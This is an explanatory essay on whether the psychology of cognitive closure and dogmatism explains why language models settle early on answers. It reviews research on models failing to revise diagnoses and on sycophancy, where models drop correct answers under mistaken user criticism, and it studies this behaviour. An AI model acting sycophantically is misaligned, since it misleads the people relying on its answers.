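# Need for cognitive closure as a model of early commitment in language models

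## What it means for a model to settle early and not revise

The need for cognitive closure is a term from social psychology for the desire for a definite answer to a question, any answer, rather than confusion and ambiguity. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski used it to explain why people often adopt an early answer on little evidence, which he called seizing, and then hold on to it, which he called freezing. Another psychologist, Milton Rokeach, looked for the source of closed-mindedness, which he called dogmatism, in the structure of a person's beliefs. Language models sometimes also settle on an early answer and keep it. Whether a theory of human psychology can explain this depends on what the models are doing, and several quite different behaviours can look the same in the record.

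In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) looked for 16 reasoning failures in models diagnosing cloud software, including one they call failure to update belief. In their example, a model investigating a fault in an online service concludes from the first alerts that Redis, a program that keeps frequently used data in fast memory, has been evicting (removing) entries to make room. The model then calls a diagnostic tool, whose output shows Redis running normally, but its final answer still gives eviction as the cause. The researchers ran six openly available models through 48,000 simulated faults and had OpenAI's GPT-5 label a sample of 3,073 records.

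Their list separates failure to update from anchoring, which they define as settling on one hypothesis too soon and neglecting the alternatives. Either can occur without the other. A model might weigh four causes and still ignore the tool's output, or consider only one cause and drop it as soon as the output arrives. Each failure was correlated with a drop of at least 15 percentage points in the share of correct diagnoses, but hard faults may well cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer. The six models are also well behind the best models of 2026.

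Early commitment means settling on one explanation before most of the evidence has come in, whether or not the explanation is right. Lock-in means early commitment followed by less revision than the later evidence warrants. A wrong first answer, even a repeated one, doesn't amount to lock-in. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 conference talk, the Anthropic reliability engineer Alex Palcuie describes a recurring incident in which Claude's servers lose a store of saved computations and have to redo the work, so requests and errors rise sharply together. Shown the graph, Claude blamed a shortage of capacity every time, and Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. This example shows a repeated wrong first diagnosis. To test for lock-in, one would have to show Claude the evidence of the lost store after it had blamed capacity, and see whether it changed its diagnosis.

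### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text. This text is the model's context, which includes the user's question, any documents or tool results, and everything the model has already written.

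Once a model has written that eviction caused the fault, that sentence sits in the context alongside the alerts and tool output and shapes every later token. This alone can let an early answer influence a later one, without anything like pride or embarrassment. Experiments are needed to determine how strong the influence is and whether it favors keeping or revising the answer.

Researchers can also use the token probabilities to measure confidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) shows a model a record of coin tosses, asks it to answer H or T for the next one, and compares the probabilities of the two letters as the first token of the reply. If H gets 0.8 and T gets 0.2, the model's confidence in heads is 80%. The other common method is to ask the model for a percentage. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) prefer this method in *BASIL*, citing evidence that stated percentages are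 better calibrated than token probabilities, meaning they come closer to how often the model is right.

Neither number shows that a model holds a belief as a person does. Atwell and colleagues treat the percentages as behavioural commitments and make no claim about what lies behind them. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach, and counts a model's choice of action as well as its stated opinion. Such numbers can still help predict whether a model will give up an answer. *Do Language Models Know When to Change Their Mind?*, one author's working report on fairly small models, measured the probability each model gave to its first answer and then presented the model with a mistaken criticism. A model with nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) gave up 22% of the correct answers it had been more confident in and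 51% of those it had been less confident in. In a model about a tenth of that size, confidence made almost no difference.

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human ratings. People choose the better of two answers, a second model learns from these choices to score answers, and the language model is trained towards answers that score well. This can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user regardless of the evidence. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the conditions in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. If raters favour answers that go along with a user's mistaken belief, the second model will score those answers higher too. Light training on that score then makes agreement more common whenever agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under heavier training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores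 can make agreement more common even without a higher average. The effect almost disappears where the model already gave nearly the same response every time, because the training then has few different answers to select from.

### How far a belief should move

To call a revision too small, one needs a standard for the right size. The usual standard is an ideal observer, a calculated reasoner that updates by Bayes' rule. For two competing explanations, A and B, the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

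odds of A against B after a clue = odds before the clue × (probability of the clue if A is true ÷ probability of the clue if B is true)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor. It measures how strongly the clue favours one explanation over the other.

Suppose the cause must be either eviction (A) or a network fault (B), with starting odds of 1 to 1. The first clue is four times as probable under A as under B, so the odds become 4 to 1 and the probability of A rises to 80%. The second clue is eight times as probable under B as under A. The odds become 4 × 1/8, or 1 to 2, and the probability of A should fall to 33%.

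A model that still reports 70% for A is locked in, even though it has lowered its estimate slightly and may have described the new clue as important. 70% corresponds to odds of 7 to 3. To move there from odds of 4 to 1, the model must have treated an 8-to-1 clue as if it were worth about 1.7 to 1.

Suppose the later clue had favoured B by only 2 to 1. The odds for A would then be 4 × 1/2, or 2 to 1, which leaves A at 67%, so a model is right to stay with A. It gives the same final answer as the locked-in model, with nearly the same confidence, and only the strength of the clue distinguishes the two.

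| Clues, in order of arrival | Start | After one clue | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 for A, then 8 to 1 for B | 50% | 80% | 33% |
| 8 to 1 for B, then 4 to 1 for A | 50% | 11% | 33% |
| 4 to 1 for A, then 2 to 1 for B | 50% | 80% | 67% |

*Probability of A for an ideal observer.*

The top two rows of the table contain the same clues in opposite orders. The ideal observer passes through 80% in one case and 11% in the other, but finishes at 33% in both because 4 × 1/8 equals 1/8 × 4. *BaRe-Mem* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents that consult other sources, proves the equivalent result for a more elaborate Bayesian model. The result holds there because the evidence enters only through sums, which don't depend on the order of their terms.

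A simple test for early settling is to show a model some clues, start again with the same clues in reverse order, and compare its final answers. The test doesn't require agreement on how strong each clue is. If the order carries no information of its own, any difference between the two answers means that at least one of them is wrong. A model that ends up closer to whichever explanation the first clue favoured is giving early evidence too much weight, or late evidence too little.

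The order in which a language model receives evidence often affects its conclusion. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compared a language model with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating an unknown curve from a few points. Given the same observations in different orders, the Gaussian process always reached the same final state, while the language model could reach different ones. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They gave models up to 16 experimental results bearing on a biological hypothesis and asked for a probability along the way. One model they had trained for the task showed a bias towards early evidence equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.26. The bias shrank when they let models write a reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards an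 answer.

The failure also seems avoidable. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) trained models to imitate a Bayesian assistant that makes recommendations to users, then shuffled the evidence and found that the order did not matter. Without such training, there is no particular reason to expect that result, because a language model computes its answer from the whole sequence of tokens in its context, and reordering the evidence changes that sequence.

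Passing the test doesn't prove that a model revises enough. A model that gave every clue half its proper weight on a logarithmic scale would treat 4 to 1 as 2 to 1 and 8 to 1 as about 2.8 to 1. It would finish at 41% in either order, but the correct answer is 33%. Failing the test doesn't prove that a model revises too little, either, since every model that Igoe and colleagues tested made larger changes than the results justified, which is close to the opposite of lock-in.

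Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent once the true explanation is fixed. Two alerts that report the same slow connection are closer to one clue than to two, so a model that barely updates on the second may be responding correctly. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a scoring scale for models that diagnose patients, gives its top mark only to answers that avoid counting related findings twice. When clues overlap, the ideal observer uses the strength of the later clue given the earlier one, and the order of the clues still doesn't affect its final conclusion.

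### Four things that look alike from outside

When a model names A at both the start and the end, the cause may be lock-in. The model may equally have had good reason to keep A, failed to understand the later evidence, or given way to pressure from someone who prefers A.

Justified persistence, the 67% case above, is easy to misjudge because people tend to look at the outcome. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that the fair test is the support the model had at the time, since good evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer. A model is locked in if it ignores strong evidence against A, even if A later proves correct, but not if it keeps A against a weak objection and proves wrong. Shapira et al. also caution that nobody knows the exact ratios outside artificial tasks, so Bayes' rule is a standard for judging revisions rather than a description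 of how models work.

A model can also keep its diagnosis because it has misread the new evidence. Riddell and colleagues list this as a separate failure, giving the example of a model that sees a memory reading go down and concludes that memory use is high. A model that misreads a clue this way sees no reason to change its diagnosis. Researchers can check for this by giving the model the later clue alone and asking which explanation the clue favours. If the model answers correctly but still doesn't change its diagnosis when the clue arrives late, misreading is a much less likely cause. Igoe and colleagues found that, on average, all of their models moved up on supporting results and down on contrary ones, so the models could at least tell the two apart.

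Pressure is harder to separate, because an opinion can be evidence. If an experienced engineer says the fault is eviction, a sensible investigator gives that opinion some weight. Atwell and colleagues account for this by asking for the same probability under three conditions: with the evidence alone, with an unnamed third party predicting the outcome, and with the user predicting it. They count as sycophancy only the additional shift in probability when the prediction comes from the user.

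Even that extra movement may not be an attempt to win approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad attached the same false claims to different sources and found that four leading models followed apparently credible sources far more often than they followed users. Telling a model that the user would never see its answer changed little. This suggests that a model that gives way is often overestimating how reliable the user's word is. Suppressing that tendency can also make a model reject correct suggestions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took up users' suggestions 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also took up the suggestions of credible sources only 27% of the time, against 98%. The suggestion was correct in half of the questions.

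A test that includes only bad objections will therefore reward stubbornness. *Do Language Models Know When to Change Their Mind?* avoids this by pairing wrong answers with valid criticism and right answers with invalid criticism, then recording whether the model revises or holds. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 2B revised 99% of its wrong answers and 87% of its right ones, so it gave way to nearly all criticism. Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B gave up only 10% of its right answers, the lowest rate of the six models in the report, but kept 36% of its wrong ones after valid criticism, the highest rate. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß found the same spread in conversations about mathematics problems, from models that resisted almost every correction, including appropriate ones, to models that a user could easily manipulate.

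## Kruglanski's theory of the need for closure and its experiments

Lachenmaier and colleagues found two extremes among models, stubbornness and pliability. In *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness*, Kruglanski (2004) derives both of these seemingly opposite traits from the need for closure and expects to find them in the same person. Someone who badly wants an answer will welcome a suggestion before they have one, but will resist the same suggestion once they have settled on something else.

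Kruglanski's theory starts from the fact that people have to act, even though they could always look for more evidence. He treats the ability to close one's mind as a rough solution. It often goes wrong, but people can usually reopen a question once they see the consequences of their answer. Everyone closes their mind in this sense many times a day, whereas Rokeach's dogmatism is a lasting organisation of a person's beliefs.

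A person may want any answer to a question or one particular answer. A college admissions officer who looks up an applicant's test score has a need for nonspecific closure, which is a desire to know the score whether it is high or low. The applicant's mother has a need for specific closure, because she wants to learn that the score is high. People may also want to avoid either kind of closure. A person may prefer to reach no verdict on which of two quarrelling friends is right, or may want to avoid one particular conclusion, such as having failed an exam.

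The needs for specific and nonspecific closure predict different behavior. In an experiment by Ditto and Lopez that Kruglanski cites, people took a test for a fictitious enzyme deficiency and decided for themselves when the test was complete. Those whose result pointed to the deficiency took longer to decide than those whose result indicated no deficiency. A need for specific closure explains this difference, because it shortens the search after good news and prolongs it after bad news. Someone with only a need for nonspecific closure, who wanted any answer, would have stopped equally soon in both cases. "Need for closure" without a qualifier means the nonspecific kind.

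### What raises and lowers the need

The need for closure grows with the benefits a person sees in having an answer and the drawbacks they see in going without one. A deadline raises it because an answer is useful now. Noise, fatigue, boredom and alcohol raise it because they make further thinking unpleasant, and an answer ends that thinking. The need also rises when a person is among people who admire decisiveness, or has to give a judgement and can't stay undecided.

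Fear of being judged wrong usually lowers the need for closure, as does having to justify one's decision to others, because both draw attention to the risks of a hasty answer. An enjoyable problem also lowers the need, since solving the problem ends the enjoyment. But Kruglanski makes an exception for answers from a source the person trusts completely, such as a parent or a guru. Someone who worries about being wrong may cling to such an answer more strongly.

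Kruglanski's theory predicts that a noisy printer and an approaching deadline should have the same effects on judgement, because both increase the need for closure. But noise and fatigue also leave people less able to think, so they might produce hasty judgements without any change in people's desire for closure.

Donna Webster's 1993 experiment, which Kruglanski describes, helps to separate the two. Participants heard a speech against student exchange programmes and estimated the speaker's real opinion. People commonly take such a speech as sincere even when they know the speaker had no choice of side, an error psychologists call the correspondence bias. Webster varied only what participants expected to do next. Some expected a comedy video, which made the current task seem dull by comparison, and others expected a lecture on multivariate statistics, which made the current task seem attractive.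 The bias was strongest among those expecting the comedy, weakest among those expecting the lecture, and intermediate in a control group.

Anticipating a comedy doesn't tire people or expose them to noise, although it might be slightly distracting. Webster also ran a version whose introduction suggested that circumstances had shaped what the author wrote. The pattern then reversed, and a higher need for closure made people less inclined to read the text as sincere. The need seems to strengthen whichever interpretation comes to mind first, which is hard to explain as a general decline in the quality of thinking.

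### From seizing to freezing

Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, distinguish two tendencies that follow from the need for closure. Urgency is the inclination to reach closure as soon as possible, which leads to seizing, and permanence is the inclination to keep it for as long as possible, which leads to freezing. Both rest on the assumption that being without an answer is unpleasant, so people want that state to end quickly and not come back.

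The desire for a lasting answer also affects which answer people choose. The theory predicts that people with a high need for closure will prefer opinions their friends share, because friends who agree won't reopen the question. They should also prefer to describe an acquaintance as intelligent rather than as having done well in one exam, because the general description applies to more situations.

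Seizing turns into freezing when a tentative guess becomes a firm belief, which Kruglanski calls crystallization. Before crystallization, a strong need for closure makes people more receptive to information, because any of it might supply the answer. Afterwards, it makes them less receptive, because new information can only disturb the answer they have. An ideal observer, for whom the order of the clues makes no difference, does not go through crystallization.

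Crystallization also makes the theory easy to abuse, because one can say that a person's belief had not yet crystallized if they listen to new evidence, and that it had if they ignore it. A fair test has to identify the moment of crystallization without relying on how the person responds to that evidence.

Vermeir, Van Kenhove and Hendrickx attempted this in 2002 with a simulated shop, in an experiment that Kruglanski reports. Participants repeatedly chose a brand of detergent or margarine. The researchers placed crystallization at the point where a shopper began to apply one rule, such as price, and kept to it until the last choice. Shoppers low in the need for closure reached that point less often. Those high in the need looked up more product information before that point than after it, while those low in the need showed no such difference. Needing less information after finding a rule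 would not by itself explain this contrast, because it should have applied to both groups.

### Experiments on early information

If people seize on what they learn first and then freeze, the order of the evidence should affect their conclusions, and more so when their need for closure is high. Psychologists call the excessive influence of early information on a judgement the primacy effect. For example, people form a better impression of a stranger when they hear praise and then criticism than when they hear the same remarks in the reverse order.

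*The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences* (Kruglanski and Freund, 1983) reports three experiments, on first impressions, ethnic stereotypes and numerical estimates, with a total of 200 high school students and 144 women training as teachers. The first experiment tested whether a greater need for closure strengthens the primacy effect, the tendency to give more weight to early information. The researchers raised the need in some participants by putting them under time pressure, and lowered it in others by making them accountable for their judgements. The primacy effect grew with time pressure and shrank with accountability.

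Kruglanski and Freund also expected time pressure to have a larger effect on people who feared evaluation. This is plausible because people with little to fear may settle early even without a deadline, so adding one would change their behavior less.

The experiment on numbers used problems whose correct answers could be calculated. Participants judged which of two events was more likely, where one event was simple and the other combined several. The chance of two heads in two coin tosses is 1 in 4, less than the chance of heads on a single toss. The chance of rolling a two or a three with a die is 1 in 3, more than the chance of rolling a two. People tend to start from the probability of the single event and adjust it too little, so they overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. Kruglanski reports that time pressure made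 both errors larger and accountability made them smaller. Because the errors are in opposite directions, a general tendency to guess high or low under pressure can't explain the result.

Deadlines and accountability might have special effects, so later experiments replaced them. Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen (1985), in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, raised the need for closure in some experiments by asking for an overall impression of a person and in another by time pressure. To make participants worry about mistakes, they sometimes stressed the harm a wrong judgement would do to the person being judged, and sometimes appealed to participants' own fear of being evaluated. Their predictions held in all three experiments.

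Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996) found that fatigue had the same effect. Psychology students played a personnel manager filling a post, some around the time of an ordinary class and others straight after a final examination. Kruglanski reports that the tired students asked for fewer pages of information about the candidate and showed markedly stronger primacy effects. Students who were accountable for their decision asked for more pages. An examination changes a student's mood as well as their energy, so this experiment alone would be weak evidence about fatigue. The evidence is stronger because deadlines and requests for an overall impression, which have little in common with an examination, also strengthened primacy effects.

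### Fewer alternatives and more confidence

According to Kruglanski, people with a high need for closure stop early because they think of fewer possibilities. In a 1987 experiment with Ofra Mayseless, participants saw close-up photographs of parts of everyday objects, such as a comb or a toothbrush, taken from odd angles. They listed everything the object might be and then picked the most likely one. The researchers raised the need for closure in some participants by telling them that intelligent people form clear-cut opinions, and lowered it in others by telling them that intelligent people recognise objects correctly. Kruglanski reports that the first group listed fewer possibilities than a control group and the second listed more.

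These instructions come close to telling people how to behave, so the experiment may measure obedience as much as a need for closure. In a companion experiment, participants could replay barely visible digits as often as they liked. Those in the low-need condition, who had been promised course credit for accuracy, replayed them most, and those in the high-need condition replayed them least. But anyone who could earn credit for accuracy would look longer, whatever their attitude to ambiguity.

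A person with only one explanation in mind also asks less useful questions. Kruglanski and Mayseless had participants test whether a stranger belonged to a given profession, such as architecture. Participants with a high need for closure preferred to ask about typical features of architects, such as an interest in visual aesthetics. But painters share that interest, so the likelihood ratio between the two professions is close to 1 and the answer barely changes the odds. Participants who wanted to avoid closure preferred to ask about features that distinguish the professions, such as mathematical ability.

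Neglecting the alternatives can also distort how people update their estimates. In 1998, Houghton and Kardes asked participants to estimate the market shares of an office furniture company and several competitors, then told them that the company was changing its spending on research or its sales force. Market shares add up to 100%, so a gain for one firm has to come from the others. Kruglanski reports that participants with a high need for closure were more likely to revise the company's share without adjusting the others to match. The error was smaller with seven competitors than with three, presumably because seven are harder to overlook.

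People who consider fewer alternatives are also more confident. Researchers found this when they put people under time pressure, exposed them to noise, gave them dull tasks or praised firm opinions in the instructions. Kruglanski proposes that people feel sure because few alternatives occurred to them, rather than becoming sure first and then dismissing the alternatives.

Confidence is the part of this evidence that is hard to explain as a sensible way to save effort. An ideal observer who had to spend effort on each clue would also look at fewer of them, but would be less confident on average. From even odds, two independent clues that each favour A by 2 to 1 justify 80% confidence in A, and four such clues justify 94%. Someone who stops after two because of a deadline is behaving reasonably, as long as they report 80% confidence.

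### The jury experiments

The experiments on first impressions show people giving late information too little weight, but they don't show the theory's other effect, that a high need for closure makes people easier to influence. Kruglanski, Webster and Klem looked for both effects in two experiments, published in 1993 in *Motivated Resistance and Openness to Persuasion in the Presence or Absence of Prior Information*.

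The researchers told each participant that the study was about how juries work. The case was a civil suit between an airline and a lumber company, and the participant discussed it with a confederate, an assistant who posed as another participant and always took the opposite side. Half the participants received a legal analysis that clearly favoured one party, which gave them a basis for a firm opinion. The others received only the facts of the case, so they had little basis for one.

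In one experiment, the researchers raised the need for closure by running a noisy, rickety computer printer throughout the session for some participants. According to Kruglanski, the noise made participants who had the legal analysis harder to persuade, while those without the analysis tended to be easier to persuade and spent less time arguing. The other experiment used scores on a questionnaire, the Need for Closure Scale, instead of noise, and found the same pattern. High scorers who had the analysis argued more than low scorers and tended to give less ground, while high scorers without it argued less than low scorers and gave more ground.

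The theory predicts that the effect of the need for closure changes sign, so that it makes people with a legal analysis harder to persuade and people without one easier to persuade. Even an ideal observer would move less with a good analysis than with a hunch, but that difference doesn't explain the reversal. Noise should have made both groups easier to persuade if it only stopped people from thinking of counterarguments, and harder to persuade if it only made them irritable and obstinate.

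Another explanation is that noise makes people rely on whatever help is nearest, which is the analysis if they have one and the partner if they don't. This would produce a crossover without any desire for an answer. The questionnaire experiment partly addresses this, because nobody in it worked through printer noise. But high and low scorers may differ in other ways, so the two experiments are more convincing together.

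Something similar may happen outside the laboratory. Strojny, Kossowska and Strojny (2016), in *When the Need for Closure Promotes Complex Cognition*, describe a study of immigrants by Kosic, Kruglanski and colleagues. A higher need for closure went with less assimilation into the host society among immigrants who first lived with people from their own country, but with more assimilation among those who first had to deal with local people. In both cases, people with a high need seem to have kept to the first community they encountered. Immigrants don't usually enter such groups at random, though, so other differences between them may have contributed.

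### Measuring the need in individuals

The questionnaire used in the jury experiments comes from Webster and Kruglanski (1994), *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure*. People rate how far they agree with 42 statements covering a preference for order and structure, a desire for predictability, decisiveness, discomfort with ambiguity and closed-mindedness. Webster and Kruglanski checked that scores differed between groups they expected to differ, compared the scores with related personality measures, and repeated earlier experiments using scores in place of time pressure or noise. High scorers, for instance, showed stronger primacy effects, as people under time pressure had.

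Steven Neuberg, Nicole Judice and Stephen West criticized the scale in 1997. They argued that it overlapped too much with the Personal Need for Structure Scale, which Neuberg had helped to develop, and that it measured more than one thing. Answers to the decisiveness statements were only weakly related to answers to the other four groups. A person could therefore get a middling total by being either decisive and relaxed about ambiguity or indecisive and troubled by it. They suggested that the decisiveness statements might reflect seizing and the remaining statements freezing.

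Kruglanski, Nadir Atash and colleagues (1997) replied in the same journal with *Psychological Theory Testing Versus Psychometric Nay-Saying*. The two sides disagreed less about the data than that title suggests. In *A cross-cultural study of the need for cognitive closure scale*, Mannetti, Pierro, Kruglanski and colleagues (2002) found that two broad factors fitted best in Croatia, Italy, the United States and the Netherlands, and noted that both the critics and the 1997 reply had found the same. *The Need for Cognitive Closure Scale* (2002) added Polish, Flemish and Korean samples, which also showed two factors.

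It remained unclear what the second factor, decisiveness, measured. In 2006, Roets, Van Hiel and Cornelis compared the factors with people's behaviour and found that decisiveness did not match seizing, nor did the other statements match freezing. In *Separating ability from need* (2007), Roets and Van Hiel offered the simpler explanation that the decisiveness statements measured how easily people make decisions rather than how much they want to. Someone who finds decisions easy will score high without particularly disliking uncertainty. The researchers wrote new statements about wanting quick and clear answers. Unlike the old statements, these predicted seizing even after accounting for ability.

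Six new statements replaced the seven old ones, leaving the scale with 41 items. Roets and Van Hiel later shortened it in *Item selection and validation of a brief, 15-item version* by keeping the three statements from each group that best fitted a single overall dimension. When 93 people answered twice, a month apart, their two scores correlated at 0.87 on the long version and 0.79 on the short one. Scores on the two versions had nearly the same relationships with authoritarianism, prejudice and other traits.

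A single dimension accounted for 23% of the variation in answers to the original 41 statements and 37% for the 15-statement version. Some of that increase was inevitable because Roets and Van Hiel chose the 15 statements for their fit and tested them on the same 1,584 people. Kruglanski and colleagues accepted the revision as an improvement in 2009. The total score now seems a reasonable measure of a broad preference, but it doesn't separate seizing from freezing. *Psychometric Properties of the Need for Cognitive Closure Scale* (2025) describes a 14-item test that Pierro and Kruglanski wrote in 2005 to try to separate the two, with seven statements on urgency and seven on permanence.

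### When a high need leads to more careful thought

Strojny and colleagues collect evidence that a strong need for closure sometimes makes people more careful. In a 2015 experiment by Jaśko and colleagues, participants saw a grid of 25 covered squares, each hiding one of two colours, and had to judge which colour was more common. They could uncover as many squares as they liked. When there was no penalty for uncovering squares and participants had no other information to go on, those with a high need for closure uncovered more squares than those with a low need. When each square carried a penalty, the difference disappeared.

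In 2000, Houghton and Grewal found that shoppers with a high need for closure looked for less information only when they knew the product and already had an opinion about it.

Strojny and colleagues explain these results as a conflict between urgency and permanence. A hasty answer satisfies urgency, but if it soon turns out to be wrong, the uncertainty returns. When looking further is cheap, a person who wants a lasting answer has good reason to look. This explanation is compatible with Kruglanski's original theory, in which nobody adopts an answer they think is false. But it also makes the theory even harder to refute, since one can attribute haste to urgency and care to permanence after the fact. The grid experiment is useful because researchers can use the price of a square to predict which tendency will prevail.

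Ability also matters. In several studies, Kossowska and Bar-Tal found that a high need went with reliance on stereotypes and on information that supported a first impression only among people who felt able to reach closure. Among people who did not, the relationship weakened or reversed. Strojny's doctoral research measured ability objectively and found a reversal among people with high ability instead. Among people with a large working memory, those with a higher need were less prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. These results are hard to reconcile if feeling able and being able have the same effect, and Strojny and colleagues treat them as separate influences. They suggest that for people with plenty of capacity, careful thinking is fast enough to satisfy both tendencies.

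### Predictions to test

A person or a model may settle on an answer early and stick with it for many reasons other than a need for closure. Testing the theory therefore requires varying how hard it is to think, or what basis there is for an opinion, and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted.

The order of information should matter more when thinking takes more effort. In the reversed-order test, the gap between people's final answers should be wider when they are under pressure and narrower when they expect to answer for their mistakes. A large gap that stays the same in all conditions would show a primacy effect but would not be evidence of a need for closure. The grid experiment suggests that the prediction is also weaker when looking further takes no effort.

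The crossover prediction is more distinctive. Raising the need for closure should make people harder to persuade if they already have a basis for an opinion, and easier to persuade if they have none. To test this, researchers have to supply or withhold that basis before measuring persuasion, as in the jury experiments. An effect in the same direction in both groups would count against the theory, however strong it was.

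Finally, a higher need for closure should make people confident earlier, after considering less evidence and fewer alternatives. To test this, researchers can give people the first few clues, ask how confident they are in their answer and what other explanations are possible, and then check how often they are right. If confidence and accuracy both rise, better use of the clues would explain the increase equally well. The theory gains support if people under pressure are more confident and name fewer alternatives, but are right no more often than people who are not under pressure.

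## Rokeach's account of dogmatism

Milton Rokeach wanted to explain why some people stay closed-minded for years, usually about politics or religion, whereas Kruglanski and his colleagues made people more closed-minded for the length of an experiment by running a noisy printer. In a 1954 article and in *The Open and Closed Mind* (1960), Rokeach looked for the cause in how a person's beliefs are organised.

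Rokeach was responding to *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), in which Theodor Adorno, Else Frenkel-Brunswik and colleagues tried to explain the appeal of fascism. They described people who idealise authority, cling to convention and condemn outsiders, and suggested that harsh parenting had made them so. To identify such people, they wrote a questionnaire called the F-scale (F for fascism). As Kruglanski recounts, critics complained that the scale neglected authoritarians on the left. Rokeach thought a communist could be as closed-minded as a fascist, so he looked for what closed-minded people have in common, whatever they believe.

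### Belief and disbelief systems

In Rokeach's terms, a person's belief system is everything they accept as true, and their disbelief system is all the alternatives they reject. In *Dogmatism and Rigidity as Determinants of Cognition*, a master's thesis written under Rokeach, McGovney (1953) adds that people most fiercely attack the alternatives closest to their own beliefs. For example, Communists attacked capitalism less fiercely than they attacked Trotskyites, whose views were much closer to their own.

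Central beliefs are about which authorities to trust and which to reject. Peripheral beliefs are those a person adopts from a trusted authority, such as a view on tariffs taken from a political party. By 1960 Rokeach had also described a layer of primitive beliefs about oneself and the world. According to Hood's encyclopedia entry *Dogmatism*, people who believe they are alone and helpless in a hostile world are especially prone to dogmatism. Dogmatic people treat their authorities as absolute, while open-minded people also rely on authorities but regard them all as fallible.

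In a closed system, each peripheral belief connects to the authority but not to the other peripheral beliefs. Suppose a party newspaper announces a record harvest and also tells its readers to eat less bread. A dogmatic reader may accept both statements on the newspaper's word and never compare them. If the newspaper reports a poor harvest the following week, the reader may change their mind at once. McGovney stresses that dogmatic people can change quickly when the authority asks them to, and that they don't resist change as such. The rest of their beliefs stay as they were. In freezing, by contrast, a person holds on to the answer itself.

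Dogmatic people can also protect their belief system by reinterpreting awkward facts to fit it, treating all opponents as much the same, or avoiding contrary information.

Rokeach held that belief systems serve both a need to know and understand the world and a need to ward off its threatening aspects. A closed system partly satisfies both, because an absolute authority supplies answers and a reason to ignore whatever might undermine them. The more threatened a person feels, the more the need for protection should outweigh the need to understand.

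### Judging a message apart from its source

People can learn from a message both about the world and about what the speaker wants them to believe. In a line Kruglanski quotes, Rokeach described open-minded people as able "to distinguish information from source of information" and to evaluate each on its merits.

A person with a closed mind has difficulty judging a claim on its merits because doing so requires comparing it with other beliefs, and their beliefs are isolated from one another. If those beliefs connect only through an authority, the easiest check is whether the authority endorses the claim. Threat adds to the difficulty, because admitting that an enemy is right about a small matter raises the possibility that the enemy is right about larger ones.

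It is reasonable to consider the source, since an expert's opinion is evidence. The dogmatic error is to let the speaker's identity settle a question that one has enough evidence to judge directly. It is unclear how closely this error follows scores on Rokeach's questionnaire. Rokeach's theory suggests that the ability to tell message from source declines steadily as scores rise, but Smith's *The Effects of Dogmatism on Message Formulation* cites a 1967 study by Gilbert Becker that found a curved relationship.

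### The Doodlebug problem

Rokeach argued that dogmatism was a difficulty in combining new beliefs into a system. He distinguished it from rigidity, psychologists' existing term for the inability to give up a habit or assumption that no longer works. He remarked that a person can tie their shoelaces rigidly but not dogmatically. To separate the two, he and McGovney used a puzzle that people could solve only by giving up several ordinary assumptions and then combining the replacements. Their colleague M. Ray Denny had devised the original version.

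Joe Doodlebug is an imaginary bug who can jump north, south, east or west, any distance of an inch or more. He can't turn around, and he must jump four times in one direction before changing to another. Joe has been jumping for exercise when his master puts down a pile of food, slightly larger than Joe, three feet to the west. Joe stops, facing north, and concludes that he needs exactly four jumps to reach the food. The puzzle is to explain why.

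The answer is that Joe had already jumped once to the east when the food appeared, so he has to make three more jumps east before he can change direction. He then takes one long sideways jump west and lands on the food. To see this, people must give up the beliefs that Joe has to face his food to eat it, that he can only jump forwards, and that he can set off in any direction when the food appears.

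McGovney gave questionnaires on dogmatism and rigidity to 109 students and chose 60 for the puzzle, 15 for each combination of high or low dogmatism with high or low rigidity. The students thought aloud so that McGovney could note when they gave up each belief. Anyone still stuck after 15 minutes received a hint that supplied one of the missing ideas, then another hint every five minutes. McGovney ended the session after 30 minutes.

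| Average time in minutes | High dogmatism | Low dogmatism | High rigidity | Low rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To give up one belief | 7.40 | 7.00 | 8.55 | 5.85 |
| To give up all three | 19.23 | 19.00 | 19.87 | 18.37 |
| From giving up two beliefs to the end | 7.68 | 6.08 | 7.20 | 6.57 |
| Whole problem | 22.62 | 21.37 | 23.05 | 20.93 |

*McGovney's results, with 30 students in each column. Each student appears in two columns.*

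Only the rigid students were significantly slower to give up the beliefs. Once students had given up two beliefs, only the dogmatic ones took significantly longer to finish. Rokeach had predicted this pattern. Dogmatic students also objected more to the puzzle. Without seeing the students' names, McGovney and Rokeach classed 50 remarks as dogmatic, such as "I don't believe he has to jump four times." Highly dogmatic students had made 33 of them.

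The difference of 1.6 minutes is weak evidence for the theory, though. A student who has given up two beliefs still has to give up the third, so the measure mixes the two abilities it was meant to separate. The time students took after giving up all three is a cleaner measure of the ability to combine beliefs, and the difference on that measure was not significant (3.25 minutes against 2.50). McGovney replied that students had done most of the combining by then. That is plausible, but McGovney had originally planned to rely on both measures.

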